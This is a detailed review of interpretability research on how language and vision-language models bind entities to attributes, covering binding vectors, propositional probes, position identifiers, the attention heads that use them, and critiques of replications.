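The 2023 method could swap identifiers but could not determine from a single passage which words were bound together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a tool for doing this. The passages described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Linear probes identified the name and attribute tokens, and the tool then matched each attribute to the name whose activation was most similar to it within the binding subspace.

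It was difficult to find the subspace without also picking up content. Feng and colleagues erased the identifiers of two pairs by moving them to their midpoint, then measured how the model's probability of a correct answer responded to small changes on the names and on the attributes. They looked for directions on the names that, combined with directions on the attributes, restored the right binding. They found these directions from the matrix of mixed second derivatives of that probability, and the strongest ones span the subspace. In Tulu-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, 50 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings of two people.

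The method used passages with two people, but the exchange also worked between the second and third person in passages with three. A competing method, which searches for a subspace by training on successful exchanges, could exchange the first two people but not the second and third. The comparison favours the idea of a shared space for identifiers over a single direction that means "first or second".

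On passages built from a template, the tool recovered all six facts in 97% of cases. The rate fell to 55% for short stories containing the same facts and to 26% for Spanish translations of those stories, although much of the drop came from the probes for the words themselves. With a random subspace of 50 dimensions, the tool almost never recovered all six. When there were three people, the tool did not clearly separate the second from the third.

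The tool's output stayed almost the same when Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the passage. With this instruction added to the template passages, the tool recovered all six facts 98% of the time, compared with 7% for asking the model directly. The bindings in the activations were intact even though the answers were wrong, so a wrong answer alone does not show that identifiers have failed. A vision-language model that reports the wrong colour may also have intact bindings.

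Binding identifiers do not necessarily give the model a complete internal description of a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B with passages that describe operations on the contents of several boxes, and reports that the residual stream at the last token did not contain the contents of all the boxes. Identifiers would let the model look up one box when asked, without ever assembling the full list.

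### From abstract numbers to order

In the passages Feng and Steinhardt used, the first person always goes with the first place, so an abstract label for "pair 0" would behave the same as a label for "came first". The position independence test can't distinguish the two, because moving a word's already computed activations doesn't change the label that earlier layers wrote into them. The test rules out a model that binds words by their positions when the question arrives, but the label could still have come from the order of mention.

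Feng and colleagues tested order directly. Adding long phrases between a name and its country made no difference to their tool, so distance does not matter much. They then tested passages that introduce Alice and Bob as friends and say that "the latter" lives in Germany and "the former" in France, so that the first country belongs to the second person. The tool bound both countries correctly in 44% of cases, compared with 0% expected from binding by order alone and 25% from binding each country at random. In 78% of the failures, it attached both countries to the same person, which suggests that order and meaning conflicted. When Feng and colleagues required the two countries to go to different people, accuracy rose to 76%.

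The model itself had similar trouble. Given sentences of the form "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it often named Alice as both the first and the second person mentioned. Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains order information because the model's bindings partly consist of that information.

Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui had taken this further in 2024 with the ordering identifier. They found a low-dimensional subspace in the activations that mainly encodes an item's place in the sequence of entities and attributes. Editing an activation along that subspace correspondingly changed which attribute the model gave for an entity. On this view, *k* is the pair's place in the order of pairs in the text. The identifier is still content-independent, but it is no longer arbitrary, because it can be predicted from that order.

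In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues described how a model could use such ranks in a process they call a lookback. In the CAPITALS example, the word "Thailand" comes after "Bob", so attention can copy Bob's rank (second) onto the activations of "Thailand", where it serves as an address. When the question mentions Bob, the model brings the same rank to the end of the prompt as a pointer. An attention head then looks back for the matching address and retrieves what is stored there. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the evidence for this account comes from passages with only two or three groups and from questions about the last word of a group. Earlier work, including that of Dai and colleagues, had found a positional mechanism in passages with seven groups, but rank alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly there. In longer lists, models supplement rank with retrieval by content.

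The more recent *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, proposes that each attribute sits in a cell indexed by two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, instead of by a single rank. Bob's country and Bob's occupation would then share an entity index but have different relation indices, whereas the 2023 account has one index for both.

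### What survived

Later work still holds that models mark bound words with a component that is separate from their content and confined to a small subspace. It also supports the finding that the model first finds the identifier of the entity in the question and then uses it to retrieve the attribute. Feng and colleagues, drawing on an earlier analysis by Prakash and others, place the first step at around layer 15 and the second at around layer 30 of a 40-layer model.

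The meaning of the identifier has changed most, from an arbitrary number to a rank. Its location has also become more specific, because in the lookback account the attribute token collects information about the entity before it instead of only receiving a matching label. Feng and colleagues suspect that the binding vectors of a name and its country are the same at around layer 15, and that the country's vector changes before the model reads it. The 2023 paper already contained one exception to binding by identifiers, and tests on longer passages have since shown that identifiers are one of several ways to retrieve a bound word.

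### A definition in three conditions

These results give a working definition that does not depend on whether an identifier is arbitrary, a rank or a place in an image. A component of a model's activations is a binding identifier if it meets three conditions, each of which an experiment can fail to confirm:

1. **It is content-independent.** The component is the same whatever the objects and attributes are. A difference vector estimated from some names and countries should therefore work on others, and ideally in a different task. The labels in the film-review task fail here, because the activations store the label itself.

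2. **The relevant tokens carry it.** The component is present on the tokens of the things that belong together, in matching form, though not necessarily as the same vector. Changing it on the tokens of either thing should move that thing to a different partner, and the same edit on unrelated tokens should not. In an image, these are the object tokens, together with any words that refer to the object.

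3. **The model uses it in retrieval.** Changing the component should make the model answer with the attribute of the object whose identifier now matches. It should not just make the model less accurate. Changing the identifiers on both sides of a pair in the same way should bring the original answer back. Probes alone cannot establish this.

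## Binding vectors shared by image tokens and text tokens

Saravanan and colleagues looked for identifiers of this kind that bind a region of an image to words. They built the Shapes task, which a model cannot solve from the image or the text alone. Each image shows two 3D objects with different shapes and colours. The text gives each object an item, named by a random capital letter, and refers to the objects only by colour. In their example, the image shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text places item P in the green object and item I in the red one. The model is asked which item the sphere contains, and the prompt ends just before the letter.

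The picture shows no letters, and the text before the question never mentions a sphere. To answer "P", the model has to connect the sphere's image tokens to the words "green object", and those words to the letter. Saravanan and colleagues suppose that the sphere's tokens, the word "green" and the letter "P" all carry binding vectors for the same number:

*Z* = *f*(sphere) + *b*ᴼ(0),  *Z* = *f*(green) + *b*ᶜ(0),  *Z* = *f*(P) + *b*ᴵ(0)

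The cube, "red" and "I" carry the vectors for number 1. The model would answer with the letter whose number matches the sphere's.

All the experiments used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open-weight model that combines the SigLIP vision encoder with a language model. It encodes an image several times, at different scales and crops, so each object appeared in two sets of image tokens, as a 5-by-5 block in each. The objects were always in the same two places.

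### Replacing one object with another

Saravanan and colleagues first tested for factorizability, as the text-only work had. They ran the model on the picture and text and stored the activations at every layer, up to the start of the question. They then replaced the activations in the sphere's region with those from a second picture, which had a yellow cone in the same place. They froze the edited activations and asked about each shape in turn, so the change could affect only the question's tokens.

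If the cone's tokens carry the same binding vector as the sphere's, the model should match the cone with item P. The table shows the average log probability of P minus that of I. Positive numbers favour P, and a difference of 4.3 means that the preferred letter is about 74 times as likely as the other. The shapes varied between samples, so "sphere", "cone" and "cube" stand for the original first object, its replacement and the second object.

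| The question is about | Activations unedited | Cone replaces sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The sphere | 4.30 | 0.28 |
| The cone | −0.51 | 3.82 |
| The cube | −4.54 | −4.42 |

The model assigned the sphere's letter to the cone, had almost no preference about which letter the sphere contained, and was unaffected on the cube. Replacing a letter's activations similarly made the model treat the object as containing the new letter.

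The model probably matches colours while it reads the text, so that the letter is already linked to the object by the time of the question. If it instead searched the text for the sphere's colour, green, only after the question and then read off the letter after that word, it would fail with the cone in place, because the cone is yellow and the text mentions no yellow object. The model still chose P. It also still chose P when Saravanan and colleagues replaced the activations on the word "green" with those on "yellow", which changed the average log probabilities by less than 0.2.

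The replacement was less complete for the second object. When asked about the cube afterwards, the model still favoured the cube's old letter by 1.4 to 1.7, or about four or five to one. It favours the second letter by only about 0.5 when asked about a shape that is in neither the picture nor the edited activations. Some information about the cube therefore remained, perhaps on image tokens outside the replaced block or in the activations of the letter itself. The paper does not discuss this.

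It also leaves the absolute probabilities unexplained. The average log probability of the right letter was −9.29 for the sphere, or about 1 in 11,000. The scored token can't have been the one the model was about to write, and the mismatch may come from how the tokenizer splits letters and spaces. Because the experiments only compare the candidate letters with each other, they show which one the model ranks highest but are weaker evidence of what it would have answered.

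### Exchanging the binding vectors

Saravanan and colleagues then used mean-difference interventions to exchange the binding vectors alone. They estimated the difference between the two vectors from pairs of samples in which the same object, such as a green sphere, is object 0 in one and object 1 in the other:

Δᴼ = *b*ᴼ(1) − *b*ᴼ(0) ≈ mean(*Z* as object 1 − *Z* as object 0)

They computed corresponding differences for colour words and letters, and used all three to exchange numbers in new samples, as in the text-only work.

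The samples used for the averages had different contents from the test samples. The averaging samples used frustums, pyramids, prisms and toroids as shapes, colours including lime and azure, and lowercase letters as items. Vectors measured on frustums and pyramids also worked on spheres and cubes, so they can't depend much on particular shapes. This is good evidence that the vectors are independent of content, but the task wording and object positions stayed the same, which made the transfer easier than the transfers between tasks in the text-only work.

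Accuracy is the share of samples in which the originally correct letter scores highest among the letters in the text, so a complete exchange should again reduce it to zero. The middle columns show the numbers the tokens should have after each edit.

| Vectors exchanged | Numbers on sphere, cube | Numbers on P, I | Accuracy, first object | Accuracy, second object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
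| Objects | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Letters | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and letters | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Objects, letters and colour words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random vectors of the same length, any of these edits | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When only the objects' vectors change, the sphere and the letter I both have number 1, so the model answers I. When only the letters' vectors change, the sphere keeps number 0, but I now has that number too, so the model again answers I. When both change, the sphere and P both have number 1, and the model returns to P. This recovery, like the one in the text-only work, is the best evidence that the image tokens and the letters carry matching labels.

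The colour edit has no effect because the question names a shape and asks for a letter, so the model only needs to get from the sphere's tokens to the letters. The word "green" mattered earlier, when it linked P to the sphere, but the letter's activations were already frozen when Saravanan and colleagues changed the colour word. Their hypothesis predicts this result, but the same thing would happen if colour words carried no binding vector, so the experiment gives no evidence that they do. Asking which item "the red object" contains might have provided some, since the model could then start from the colour word in the text.

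The paper does not state the number of samples per cell, but every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.05, which is consistent with 20. With 20 samples, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83%. The effects are large enough that this uncertainty hardly affects the main conclusion, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.95 may be a single sample.

### One model and two objects

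Saravanan's master's thesis, *Towards understanding Compositionality in Vision-Language Models* (2025), repeats these experiments with the same model and the same table. No published study seems to have repeated the exchange of binding vectors on a different vision-language model, so it is unclear how much the result depends on LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, multiple crops or training.

The closest follow-up, *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), reuses the task but varies the language of the text and the language of the question independently. The main model was a LLaVA-OneVision-type model with 7 billion parameters, and the paper mentions additional runs on Qwen2.5-VL. With everything in English, the model preferred the right letter in 99.5% of cases, by an average margin of 5.45 in log probability. These figures were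 99.0% and 5.10 for French text with an English question, and 90.0% and 2.80 for Mandarin text with an Arabic question.

The model can therefore link a picture to a letter through the French word for green as well as the English one, which is consistent with a label that doesn't depend on the word. But the scores measure only task success, so they can't show that a binding vector is responsible. Part of the drop for distant languages also has little to do with binding. Arabic prompts were about 28% longer than English ones in tokens, the context limit cut off 12% of them, and the margin was lower even when text and question were both in Arabic.

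Chakraborty and colleagues also swapped the internal states at the two objects' token positions, one layer at a time. The score of the correct letter fell most for swaps at around layer 15 when there was a single language, and at around layer 20 when the languages differed. Saravanan and colleagues edited all layers at once, so this adds some information about which layers matter.

However, this result doesn't fit the binding-vector account well. Swapping whole states moves each object's content together with its number, so the sphere should still have number 0 and still lead to P. A fall in the score suggests that the model also uses something that stays at the old location. The fall could also just reflect disruption, because a change at a single layer doesn't undo what earlier layers have done to all the other tokens. Swapping other blocks of image tokens as a control would make it easier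 to separate the two possibilities.

The other limit is that the tests use only two objects, so a vector that only encoded "the other one" would pass all of them. With three objects, a researcher could check that adding a particular difference pairs the sphere with one particular partner. Tests with more objects would show whether the labels become harder to tell apart, as they seem to in long passages of text.

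The Shapes task also reveals little about errors, because the unedited model made none. The same model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, does much worse on crowded photographs. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it on groups of three to six objects of the same kind, with questions such as what colour the leftmost car is. It answered 72.3% correctly, and in 18.6% of all cases it gave the attribute or position of another object in the group. In about 77% of these errors, the answer came from an object next to the right one. Most groups had only three objects, so picking one of the others at random would give a neighbour roughly 60% of the time. This modest excess is what one would expect if labels depended on position and neighbouring labels were easily confused, but it could also come from the vision encoder, which mixes information between nearby patches.

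### A number or a place

Saravanan and colleagues describe the binding vectors as abstract, but their design makes it hard to tell whether the vectors encode an abstract object number or a position. The objects always appeared in the same two places, so "object 0" was always the object in the first place.

Saravanan and colleagues tested whether binding is independent of position. They raised the rotary position numbers of the first object's tokens and lowered those of the second's, by up to 120 steps, until each object had moved past the other's original position. They did the same with the colour words and the letters, by up to nine steps. The model preferred the right letter at every setting.

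This rules out the possibility that the model answers the question by finding an object, or a letter, through its position number in the sequence. The vectors themselves could still encode position. The vision encoder processes the picture before the backbone assigns these numbers, so changing a token's rotary number afterwards doesn't change the encoder's output. In another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues could read an object's rank from the encoder's output with probes.

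A stronger reason to think that the number on the image tokens comes from position in the image is that these tokens precede the text, so the sphere's tokens are the same whichever object the text names first. Their number therefore can't depend on the order of mention, as the identifiers in text-only models seem to, and must come from the image.

The example that Saravanan and colleagues give for estimating Δᴼ supports the same conclusion. The two samples have identical text, but the green sphere is object 0 in one and object 1 in the other. Since there are only two places, the sphere must have moved to the other one. If the model's label for the sphere had stayed the same, the average difference between the samples would contain no change of label, and adding it to new objects would not have redirected the answers. Adding it reversed nearly all of them, so the model's label for an object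 changes when the object changes place.

The letters are harder to interpret. A letter might encode its object's place, which the model would have to copy from the picture while reading "green". Or it might encode the order in which it was mentioned, and the model would match the first place to the first sentence. If the text always named the object in the first place first, a model that ignored colours could produce every row of the table above. It would choose P for the sphere because both came first, and each exchange of vectors would have the same effect.

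An object's place in the picture and its order of mention in the text therefore needed to vary independently, and the paper does not establish that they did. Its notation gives an object, its colour word and its letter the same index, which suggests that the two orders usually agreed. The example pair is an exception, because "green" comes first in the text wherever the sphere stands. If the differences for the letters came from pairs like this one, only the picture changed within each pair, so any difference on the letter P must have come from the picture. The shared label would then be a copy of the object's place. But the paper doesn't report how many test samples had the orders reversed, or the accuracy on those samples.

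The edited region adds to the doubt about what the vectors represent. Each object covered 25 tokens in each crop, but the interventions worked best when Saravanan and colleagues also included three tokens of padding on every side. This enlarged the block to 11 by 11, or 121 tokens, 96 of them outside the object. They don't report results without the padding. The padding may have helped because some information about the object probably spills into neighbouring tokens in the encoder. But the background could also hold part of the label, and Cui and colleagues found that spatial information in the models they studied extends well beyond the objects. In either case, the experiment locates the binding vector in a region around the object, and Saravanan and colleagues didn't run a control edit on an equally large block of empty background.

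A better design could separate these possibilities by measuring Δᴼ on objects placed side by side and applying it to objects in new positions, such as one above the other. Δᴼ should still work there if it encodes an abstract number, but not if it encodes exact location. If it encodes rank, the result would fall somewhere in between, depending on how the model orders objects in two dimensions. Researchers could also reverse the order of mention in half of the samples and report the two halves separately.

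Whether the labels are abstract numbers or encode location matters for explaining binding errors. If they are abstract numbers, there is no particular reason why being close together would make two objects easier to confuse. If they encode location, nearby objects could have similar labels, and a label could become less reliable whenever the encoder represents location poorly. Assouel and colleagues start from the possibility that the labels encode location.

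## Position identifiers and the attention heads that use them

Assouel and colleagues released their study of position identifiers in June 2025 and revised it that December. The June version covered only Qwen2-VL-7B, and its main text described two kinds of attention head. The revised version describes three kinds and covers seven models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters), LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion), and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model used in the binding-vector experiments.

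Assouel and colleagues propose that a model finds an object's position and then uses that position to look up the object's features. They mention a parallel in cognitive science, Zenon Pylyshyn's visual indexing theory, which proposes that people bind an object's features using visual indices that contain no information about those features.

### The scene description task

In the scene description task, a model sees an image of several coloured shapes and an unfinished sentence that names all of them except one. If the image shows a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the prompt is "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", and the model should continue with "green triangle". Each shape measures 56 by 56 pixels, so in Qwen2-VL it covers four image tokens.

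The prompt doesn't describe the missing object, which the study calls the target, so the model can't find it by matching words to image tokens, as it could if the question were about "the triangle". Instead, the model has to track which objects the sentence has already covered and work out which one is left.

When every colour and shape appears only once, as in this example, a model could answer correctly without binding anything. The image contains red, blue and green, and the sentence has used red and blue, so the model could answer "green" by elimination. Elimination fails when objects share features. If the image shows all four combinations of red, blue, square and circle, the three named objects already use both colours and both shapes, so no unused feature identifies the fourth. A right answer about distinct objects is therefore weak evidence of binding, and the case for position identifiers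 depends on experiments that change the model's activations.

### One example in three stages

Suppose the square is on the left, the circle in the middle and the triangle on the right. According to Assouel and colleagues, the model finds the missing object in three stages:

1. **ID retrieval heads** work at the words that describe an object. At "red square", they compare a query built from the words with the keys of the image tokens, and match the square's tokens because of their colour and shape. What they copy back is the square's place, so the words "red square" now have a label that stands for "left". The words "blue circle" get the label for "middle" in the same way.
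2. **ID selection heads** work at the last token of the prompt. They read the labels for "left" and "middle" from the earlier words and produce the label of the object that the sentence has not named, which is "right".
3. **Feature retrieval heads** also work at the last token, but in later layers. They use the label for "right" as a query, match the keys of the triangle's image tokens, and copy the colour found there. The model then writes "green".

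The retrieval heads search the image tokens by content and return a position. The feature retrieval heads use a position to look up content. If this is correct, the image tokens must carry their position in their values when the retrieval heads read them, and in their keys when the feature retrieval heads do. Researchers can test both predictions by editing keys and values separately.

### Finding the heads by patching

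To identify the heads, Assouel and colleagues ranked them by causal mediation score, using images with only two objects. For example, suppose the clean image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "In this image there is a red square and a", so that the right continuation begins with "blue". The prompt stays the same in the counterfactual run and only the image changes:

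| Kind of head | Counterfactual image | Tokens patched | Predicted answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Square and circle trade places | "red square" | Red | 12 to 16 |
| ID selection | Square and circle trade places | Last token | Red | 18 to 19 |
| Feature retrieval | The circle is green | Last token | Green | 20 to 27 |

In the first condition, the counterfactual image has the square on the right, so a retrieval head should write the label for "right" at the words "red square". Patching this output into the clean run gives the square the wrong label. The selection heads then treat the right-hand position as already described and select the left one, which contains the red square in the clean image, so the model repeats "red". A head that responded only to the square's colour or shape would have about the same output in both runs, so patching it would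 change little.

The second condition uses the same two images but patches the last token. In the counterfactual run the unnamed circle is on the left, so a selection head should produce the label for "left", which leads to the red square in the clean image. The repeated answer "red" is informative because the target is a blue circle in both runs, so a head that had already fetched the target's colour would leave the answer at "blue".

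In the third condition, any head that delivers the target's colour to the last token will push the answer towards "green". This identifies the heads that carry the colour but doesn't show how they locate it. A head that searched by content or copied the colour from elsewhere in the text would also get a high score. Showing that these heads use position to find the colour requires editing their queries or the keys they match.

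The two-object design also leaves some doubt about what the selection heads compute. With two objects, "not on the right" and "on the left" lead to the same answer, so a head that passed on the position to avoid would score as well as one that computed the position to describe.

The heads also differ a lot in the size of their effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores are about 2 for feature retrieval heads, 0.5 for selection heads and 0.2 for retrieval heads. The scores are differences between logits, so a score of 2 means that the odds of the predicted answer against the right one increase about sevenfold, while a score of 0.2 means that they increase by a factor of only about 1.2. The small effect of a single retrieval head is not surprising, since the other retrieval heads still supply the right label and the wrong label has to pass through two more stages. However, the small effect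 makes it easier for sampling noise to change which heads count as retrieval heads.

In the June version, Assouel and colleagues gave somewhat different layers for Qwen2-VL, with the heads that compute the target's position in layers 18 to 21 and the feature retrieval heads in layers 21 to 27. An appendix described "semantic matching heads" in layers 15 to 17, which became the retrieval heads of the revised version. The stages come in the same order in both versions, but the boundaries between them are approximate.

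*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* (2026), a blog post, is the only independent attempt to repeat the study. It used one sample per patching condition to save money. It found a similar progression of stages in most models, and also in Idefics2-8B, for which the original study reported only similarity results. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, however, the three kinds of head were intermingled across layers, though with one sample per condition this difference could be noise.

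### The stages in the residual stream

Unedited activations also provide evidence for the stages. Assouel and colleagues collected the last token's activations from 7,200 trials in which six objects stood in two columns. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the activations along the top two. At layer 19, the points grouped by the target's place, with its colours and shapes mixed together. At layer 27, they grouped by colour and shape, with the places mixed. The activations at layer 27 may still encode place, because the plot shows only the two largest directions of variation.

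The similarity analysis described earlier showed the same two phases at the last token, and it also gives evidence for the first stage. Assouel and colleagues applied it to the comma after each named object because they had found that commas contain information about the object just described. At the commas, the activations reflected the object's position most strongly in layers 14 to 17, close to the layers of the retrieval heads. Assouel and colleagues had reported in June that earlier layers at these tokens mostly reflect the object's colour and shape, which the text states.

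The blog post found the three peaks in the same order, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the evidence at the last token for the target's place was weaker than in the original. In Qwen2-VL, the target's features produced an extra peak in the first layers, before the model should be able to identify the target. The design of the images may explain this extra peak. Every image in a dataset contains the same set of objects, so the missing object determines which objects are named. Trials with the same target therefore share the same words, and the last token could be similar across them before it receives anything from the image.

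### What the heads attend to

In the June version, Assouel and colleagues also checked which tokens the heads attend to. They used images of four objects in a two-by-two grid and averaged the attention of the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Consistent with their proposed roles, the retrieval heads attended from the words for an object to that object's image tokens, and the feature retrieval heads attended from the last token to the target's image tokens.

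The selection heads attended mostly to the words describing the most recently named object, including the comma after it. This fits the idea that they read position identifiers stored in the text, but it doesn't fully explain how they choose, because when the sentence has named two of four objects, the second object's position alone doesn't determine which positions are still free.

Some heads suggest how the model might fill this gap. Qwen2-VL tends to list objects in raster order, from left to right and top to bottom. One head in layer 17 attends from the words for one object to the image tokens of the next object in this order, even when the caption lists the objects in a different order. A head in layer 19 may attend to the first object not yet named, because it attended back to the first object when a caption skipped it. Assouel and colleagues found these heads while searching for heads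 of the first kind. Part of the selection may therefore take place while the model is still processing the descriptions. The three stages are a simplified account of what the highest-scoring heads do on average.

### Redirecting the answer in realistic images

Attention heads identified using images of coloured shapes might behave differently in more complex images. To check this, Assouel and colleagues generated 200 images with a 3D graphics engine. Each showed two animals of different colours (camels, dolphins or elephants in green, red or white) on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. The animals' positions varied, but one was always clearly to the left of the other. The model received a prompt such as "There is a red dolphin and a" and normally continued with the other animal.

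They then used a mean-difference intervention to replace the label for one side with the label for the other, to make the model describe the wrong animal. They edited the outputs of the retrieval and selection heads, but edited the queries of the feature retrieval heads because the hypothesis is that these heads search by place. The query edit helps address the doubt left by the third patching condition, since a head that searched by content should not respond to a change of place in its query.

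At the best settings of a sweep, these edits succeeded more than 79% of the time for every model and kind of head. For comparison, a damaged model that picked one of the two animals at random would give the predicted colour about half the time. An edit strength of 1 would replace one average label with the other, but the sweep went up to about 100 for the retrieval and feature retrieval heads. Such large edits could push activations far outside their normal range, so results at high strengths are weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

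The blog post's replication of this experiment did not reproduce the high accuracies for the retrieval heads in the LLaVA models. It may have selected the wrong heads because it used single-sample scores, especially as each retrieval head has only a small effect. The post reported no similar problem for the other two kinds of head or for the Qwen models.

Assouel and colleagues also tried photographs from COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes. Nobody knows in advance which labels a model would give to the objects in a photograph, so they assumed that the order of the labels follows the order in which the model lists the objects. The procedure had three steps:

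1. On one set of photographs, they gave the model the prompt "In this image there is 1. a" and saved the outputs of the selection heads just before it named the first object. The average of these outputs served as an estimate of the first object's label.
2. On other photographs, they let the model list the objects and then filled the first one into the prompt, for instance "In this image there is 1. a cat 2. a".
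3. They replaced the selection heads' outputs at the last token with the average from the first step, and predicted that the model would name the cat again.

The researchers took the results as evidence that the models use position identifiers in real-world images too. But the average was taken when the model was about to begin a list, so it may contain a signal to name the first item as well as a position, and either would make the model repeat the cat. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the selection heads help decide which object comes next, but gives weaker evidence about whether they use position to do so. The blog post again reported lower accuracies for the LLaVA models.

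The improvement on spatial questions, mentioned earlier as a control, has a similar limit, because a researcher has to know where the right answer is to choose a label that helps. Assouel and colleagues added the labels to the outputs of the 100 highest-scoring selection heads. The improvement shows that the models can use a place supplied from outside, and suggests that many of their errors occur when they work out the place themselves. In the blog post, the Qwen models improved similarly, but the LLaVA models did not.

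### Swapping the keys of two objects

The proposal requires the labels to be on the object tokens, where the feature retrieval heads can match them. Assouel and colleagues tested this in June with Qwen2-VL-7B. The images showed four objects, each with its own colour and shape, in a two-by-two grid, and the prompt had the form "In this image, the color of the square is".

Suppose the square is red and stands at place A, and a blue circle stands at place B. The researchers computed the mean difference between the keys at the two places over many images, written *D*, and edited the keys at layer *l* as follows:

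*K*′(square) = *K*(square) + *D*ₗ(A→B)

*K*′(circle) = *K*(circle) − *D*ₗ(A→B)

The value vectors did not change, so the square's tokens still carried red and the circle's tokens still carried blue. If the model retrieves the colour of whatever is at place A, its query should now match the circle's tokens, and it should answer "blue".

This happened in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places, when the edit covered layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are. (Qwen2-VL's layers run from 0 to 27, so 28 is probably one past the last layer.) The edit was far less effective before layer 21. This is expected, since the heads in those layers should match on colour and shape, and changing the place in the keys should affect them little.

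However, the edit was also far less effective when it covered all the layers at once, including the ones where it worked. The June version does not explain why. Moving the keys in early layers may disturb the matching of words to image tokens, so that the later heads have no reliable place to search for. This seems more likely than the early edits making the model retrieve place B and the late edits bringing it back to the red square, because the early edits alone mostly did not redirect the answer.

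A related experiment by Assouel and colleagues on the values of the image tokens in layers 5 to 15 also had a significant effect on the answers. This supports the other half of the proposal, that the early heads read a position from the tokens they match.

In the revised version, Assouel and colleagues extended the key swap to six models. They edited the layers that contain the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads and reported that the edit was highly effective in every model. They used a strength of 2, which moved each key by twice the average difference, whereas the June edit moved it by exactly that difference.

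The blog post did not obtain similar results. With the published prompt, the LLaVA models ended their answer without naming any colour, so the author added "Answer:" to the end of the prompt. Accuracy was still below the original figures, and using 36 samples instead of one to identify the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B did not help. The post suggests that the result may depend on the prompt's wording and on how the researcher assigns tokens to objects. The key swap is the most direct evidence that the labels are on the object tokens, so an exact replication would be valuable.

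The study changed the queries in the animal images and the keys in the images of coloured shapes, in separate experiments. A further test would be to change both in the same experiment. If the queries and keys have matching labels, changing both in the same way should restore the original answer, as it did for binding vectors in text-only models and in LLaVA-OneVision.

### Removing the heads in a counting task

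Assouel and colleagues also asked whether these heads matter when a model counts. They chose Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which did best on the task. Each image had three to eight different objects, drawn from four shapes and four colours, at random places in a three-by-three grid. They prompted the model to write a numbered list of the objects and then give the total.

They ranked the 2,560 heads by the highest of each head's three mediation scores. Accuracy was 0% when they ablated the top 250 heads and near 70% when they ablated the bottom 500.

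The ablation shows that counting depends on heads that score highly on scene description, so the two tasks use some of the same heads. It doesn't show what the heads do in the counting task, or that the model failed because it lost its position identifiers.

The 0% accuracy suggests wider damage than a loss of binding. The total is always one of six numbers, so a model that had lost track of the objects but still wrote a plausible number should be right some of the time, or about 17% of the time if the six totals are equally common. The model seems instead to have stopped giving usable answers or to have been wrong in a consistent way, for instance by always stopping too early. Setting a head's output to zero can cause this kind of breakdown even if the head has little to do with binding, because later layers normally receive a nonzero output from it.

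The top 250 also include all three kinds of head. Feature retrieval heads deliver colours to the answer, and a model without them might be unable to name the colour of a single shape on an empty background, a task that involves no binding. The test would be more specific if researchers ablated each kind of head separately, replaced its output with its average instead of zero, and checked whether the model could still describe an image with one object.

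In the blog post's version of this experiment, accuracy was similar after removing the top heads and after removing the bottom heads, whereas the original study reported gaps of more than 80 percentage points. The blog post ranked the heads using a single sample per condition, so its top 250 may have left out many of the important ones, and its result doesn't refute the original. The result does show that the effect depends on a reliable ranking, and the link between position identifiers and counting remains one of the less certain parts of the original study.

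### Learned or built in

Assouel and colleagues argue that the labels are more than the built-in position encoding passed from layer to layer. The mechanism also requires the patches of one object to come to share a label and each of the three kinds of head to do its particular job, which position encoding alone does not provide. They add that they edited the keys before the backbone applied its rotary encoding, so the effect of the swap does not depend on that encoding.

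The point about the rotary encoding is correct, but both it and the position test on LLaVA-OneVision are limited, because the information about place in the token's vector could have come from the vision encoder.

The experiments give mixed support to the idea that an object's patches share one label. In the key swap, the objects were always in the same four places, so the swap would work without a shared label if each image token simply stored its own coordinates. Adding the average difference between A and B would then move every token of the square to the coordinates of the matching token of the circle. The animal images are a better test because the exact positions varied and only the left-to-right order was constant, but rough coordinates that distinguish the left half of the image from the right would probably be enough to produce the same result. Better evidence comes from the Qwen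 models, in which the labels reflect an object's place relative to the other objects more than its place in the image. Coordinates copied from the encoder would not show this pattern.

It is much clearer that the heads are learned. All the heads in a layer have the same structure and differ only in their weights, which come from training. An untrained copy of Qwen2-VL would have the same position encodings, but nothing would make one group of heads search by content and another by place. It is unclear why training produces this division. Assouel and colleagues mention two possible causes, the architecture and the statistics of the training data. Attention keeps the vectors it matches separate from the ones it copies, which makes it easy to use one piece of information as a pointer to another.

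Research on text-only models suggests that this general kind of pointer doesn't require visual position encoding. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how such models continue abstract patterns and also found three kinds of head. Some heads in early layers turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other, others in middle layers predict the next variable in the sequence, and a third kind in late layers retrieves the word that the predicted variable stands for. The last step resembles feature retrieval, with a variable in place of a location. But the early steps do a different job from those in vision-language models, and Assouel and colleagues argue that the two circuits are different.

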